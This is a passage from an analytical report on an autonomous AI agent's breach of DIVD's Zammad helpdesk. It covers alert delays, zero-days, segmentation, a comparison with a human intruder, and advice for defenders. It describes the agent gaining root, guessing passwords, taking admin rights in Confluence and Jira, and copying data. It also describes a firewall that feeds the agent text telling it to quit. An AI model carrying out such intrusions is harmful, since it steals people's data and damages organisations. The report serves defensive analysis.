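DIVD took even longer to respond. WATTBA reports 19 hours between the first alarm and DIVD's first action. If both figures are right, someone looked at the alert after seven hours, and DIVD acted 12 hours after that. The person who looked may have misjudged the alert at first or needed time to find out what was happening and who could switch systems off.

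| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Search for leaked secrets to stolen data, in Microsoft's example | 5 minutes |
| Break-in at DIVD to the first alert | Up to 15 minutes |
| Compromised account to deep access, in Google's example | 15 minutes |
| First targeting to privileged access, in the FBI's fastest cases | Under 3 hours |
| DIVD's alert to somebody examining it | 7 hours |
| DIVD's alert to DIVD's first action | 19 hours |

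An attack as fast as Microsoft's example could have ended before DIVD's alert arrived. An attack at the pace of the FBI's fastest cases would have left DIVD more than two hours to respond after the alert, and the seven-hour delay was long enough for two such attacks. The attack on DIVD was much faster at the start, when the agent or its operator gained full control of the helpdesk machine within seconds.

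How much the delay mattered depends on when the data left the network, which DIVD is not reported to have said. If the agent copied the helpdesk's contents in the first 15 minutes, a volunteer who read the alert immediately could not have stopped the copying. A prompt response would still have cut short the many hours the agent then spent trying to reach other systems. If it copied them at three in the morning, the unread alert probably mattered more than anything the agent did.

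### The Zammad version and the outdated software

Public reports do not give the version of Zammad that DIVD ran. DIVD says the intruders got in through a flaw that can be used without a login. That flaw affects versions 6.3.0 to 6.5.4, according to Help Net Security, so if DIVD's account is right, DIVD must have been running one of those versions.

Upgrading to version 7 before 21 September would therefore have blocked this way in. The second flaw would have remained, but the intruders could not have used it without another way in, and there is no sign that they had one.

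It is harder to say whether DIVD was careless. According to press reports of the November account, some of DIVD's software was out of date, and this may have included Zammad. Version 7 of Zammad had been out for months, but version 6.5 still received security fixes, so an organisation could install every fix promptly and remain on version 6. DIVD's policy of monthly updates would not necessarily have moved it to version 7, because a major upgrade takes more work and can break things people rely on.

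If DIVD was running 6.5.4, it had the newest release of a line the maker still supported. If it was running 6.3.0, it had missed a long series of fixes, and the criticism would be much fairer. DIVD could not have known in either case that version 7 blocked an undiscovered flaw, although such lucky protection is one reason to stay up to date.

### What the zero-days do to the argument

The two zero-days do not fit the British centre's description of easy openings. It is hard to blame the breach on poor security maintenance when only the attacker knew about these flaws.

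The zero-day gave the intruders access only to the helpdesk machine. The harm they could do from there depended on what that machine could reach and how soon somebody noticed. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues, based on another agent's attack in July, that an attack using a zero-day can trigger the same defences as one using a known flaw, because those defences look for the intruder's methods rather than a particular flaw. Sophos sells such defences, but DIVD's experience supports this point, since an alert came within 15 minutes.

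The two zero-days are not good evidence that the agent mattered either, because a person who knew about them could also have entered DIVD's helpdesk. Even if an AI found them, its contribution was research done before the break-in and did not depend on the agent's freedom to choose its steps inside the network.

Ordinary failings therefore explain the entry poorly, since the upgrade would have stopped it only by accident. Ordinary failings explain the later hours much better, because an unread alert has the same effect whether the intruder got in through a ten-year-old flaw or an unknown one.

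### Segmentation and noise

Segmentation kept the intruder away from DIVD's most sensitive systems, according to press reports of the November account. DIVD also credited its staff's response, but nobody acted against the intruder for the first 19 hours, so only segmentation protected those systems during that time. The agent still gained administrator rights in Confluence and Jira.

In the Flemish case, the attacker also used an AI agent, but a single break-in exposed data from 82 municipalities because the company stored it all together. The company and the institute differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't measure the effect of segmentation. The comparison does suggest that a network's layout can affect the size of a loss more than the attacker's speed does.

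DIVD's segmentation withstood about a day of attempts by an agent that the investigators considered clumsy. This is consistent with Eye Security's view that agents do not break existing controls. A better agent with two weeks, like the one at the telecommunications company, would have been a harder test of the segmentation.

The agent's burst of password guesses should have helped DIVD, because monitoring systems are built to notice such activity. A careful human intruder exploiting the same flaws might have avoided it and stayed hidden for weeks. In that respect, DIVD may have been better off with this agent than with a skilled person. But it is unclear what set off the first alert. If the break-in itself did, a careful intruder would have triggered it too.

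Noise can also overwhelm defenders. On 17 November, more than 800 security managers, investigators and researchers held an emergency session on ARTEX, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a briefing from it. The briefing warned that logging and other defensive tools can slow down or fail under the load from groups of agents, according to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. DIVD's tools, however, did produce a useful alert, which nobody looked at in time.

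### What a person could have done in seven hours

Any answer to this question is an inference, because it requires comparing the breach with a hypothetical attack by a competent human. In that attack, the intruder knows of the same two flaws and has a tested way to exploit them, and DIVD leaves the alert unexamined for the same seven hours.

Such a person could probably have gained root almost as quickly as the agent, because once somebody has prepared the method, a person only has to start it and the computer carries it out. The 49,000 email addresses and the titles of 41,000 tickets come to only a few megabytes of text. A person who knew how helpdesk software stores its records could have found and copied them within an hour or so.

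A person might also have taken over the administrator's session, even a few minutes after the login, because sessions usually last much longer than that. It seems plausible that someone experienced could then have got into Confluence and Jira in the remaining hours, but doubtful that a beginner could have.

At the median pace Unit 42 measured, a human attacker could run about 1,050 commands in seven hours. That is plenty for a planned theft but not for trying every possible route through an unfamiliar network. The agent wrote an average of about 270 scripts every seven hours, and a person would have explored far fewer dead ends. Segmentation stopped the agent too, so the extra exploration apparently gained it little of value.

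Therefore, a human intruder could probably have caused most of the known harm before anyone at DIVD looked at the alert. The agent's autonomy would have mattered more if DIVD had responded quickly. If a volunteer had isolated the helpdesk half an hour after the break-in, a person might still have been exploring the machine, while a fast agent could already have copied its contents and moved on. Autonomy would also have mattered more after the first seven hours, as a lone human began to tire.

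This comparison leaves out whether a person would have attacked DIVD at all. An operator who had to stay up all night to steal a volunteer organisation's email addresses might have chosen a more profitable target or given up. An agent that costs a few dollars to run makes an attack worthwhile even when the likely reward is small. The agent's largest effect may have been that the breach happened at all, but no one can tell from DIVD's logs whether that is true.

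### Advice to defenders

DIVD's immediate advice was only to upgrade Zammad or take it offline. The agencies' broader recommendations are mostly familiar, and several closely match the points where DIVD was weak or strong.

Preventing another unread alert requires people more than technology. Tim Burke, who runs the IT service company Quest Technology Management, told Muncaster that organisations without a dedicated security team still need somebody who knows what is happening and can act quickly. He said they should decide in advance who may isolate a machine or block an account, and use the first hour for containment. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) adds that outside investigators may be fully booked during a wave of attacks, so organisations should arrange their help beforehand.

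This advice is hard for a body like DIVD to follow, because a night watch is expensive and DIVD had lost its government subsidy. It could instead let software disconnect a machine automatically after a serious alert, though false alarms would occasionally shut down the helpdesk. That seems a reasonable trade for an organisation that can survive a night without its helpdesk. The British centre expects defensive AI to become the best answer in time, but says it needs to mature and that basic measures should come first.

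Those measures begin with reducing what an attacker can reach. The British centre and the FBI both advise organisations to list everything they expose to the internet, and the British centre recommends restricting as much of it as possible to staff and partners. After its own ARTEX breach, WorkOS admitted security failings and late detection, cut its internal tools off from the internet, and began using ARTEX to look for its own weak points. A helpdesk is harder to hide because the public must be able to write to it, but its staff pages do not have to be public.

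The agencies also recommend limiting what each account may do and how many requests it can make in a given time. These limits would slow down password guessing by a person or an agent. The British centre suggests placing decoys where no legitimate user would go. A decoy wastes an agent's time and should work especially well against an agent that tries everything. It also gives an early warning, but at DIVD another warning would have helped only if someone had been awake to read it.

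Some defences exploit how the agents behave. Lahousse reports that Eye Security set a customer's firewall to answer ARTEX's requests with text telling the agent to give up on the target, and the attack traffic fell. This takes little effort, but anyone with a copy of the agent's code can presumably stop it from obeying the text. Network segmentation doesn't depend on the attacker's software in this way. *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) reports that Plattner named segmentation and installing available updates among the basic measures that many German organisations still neglect.
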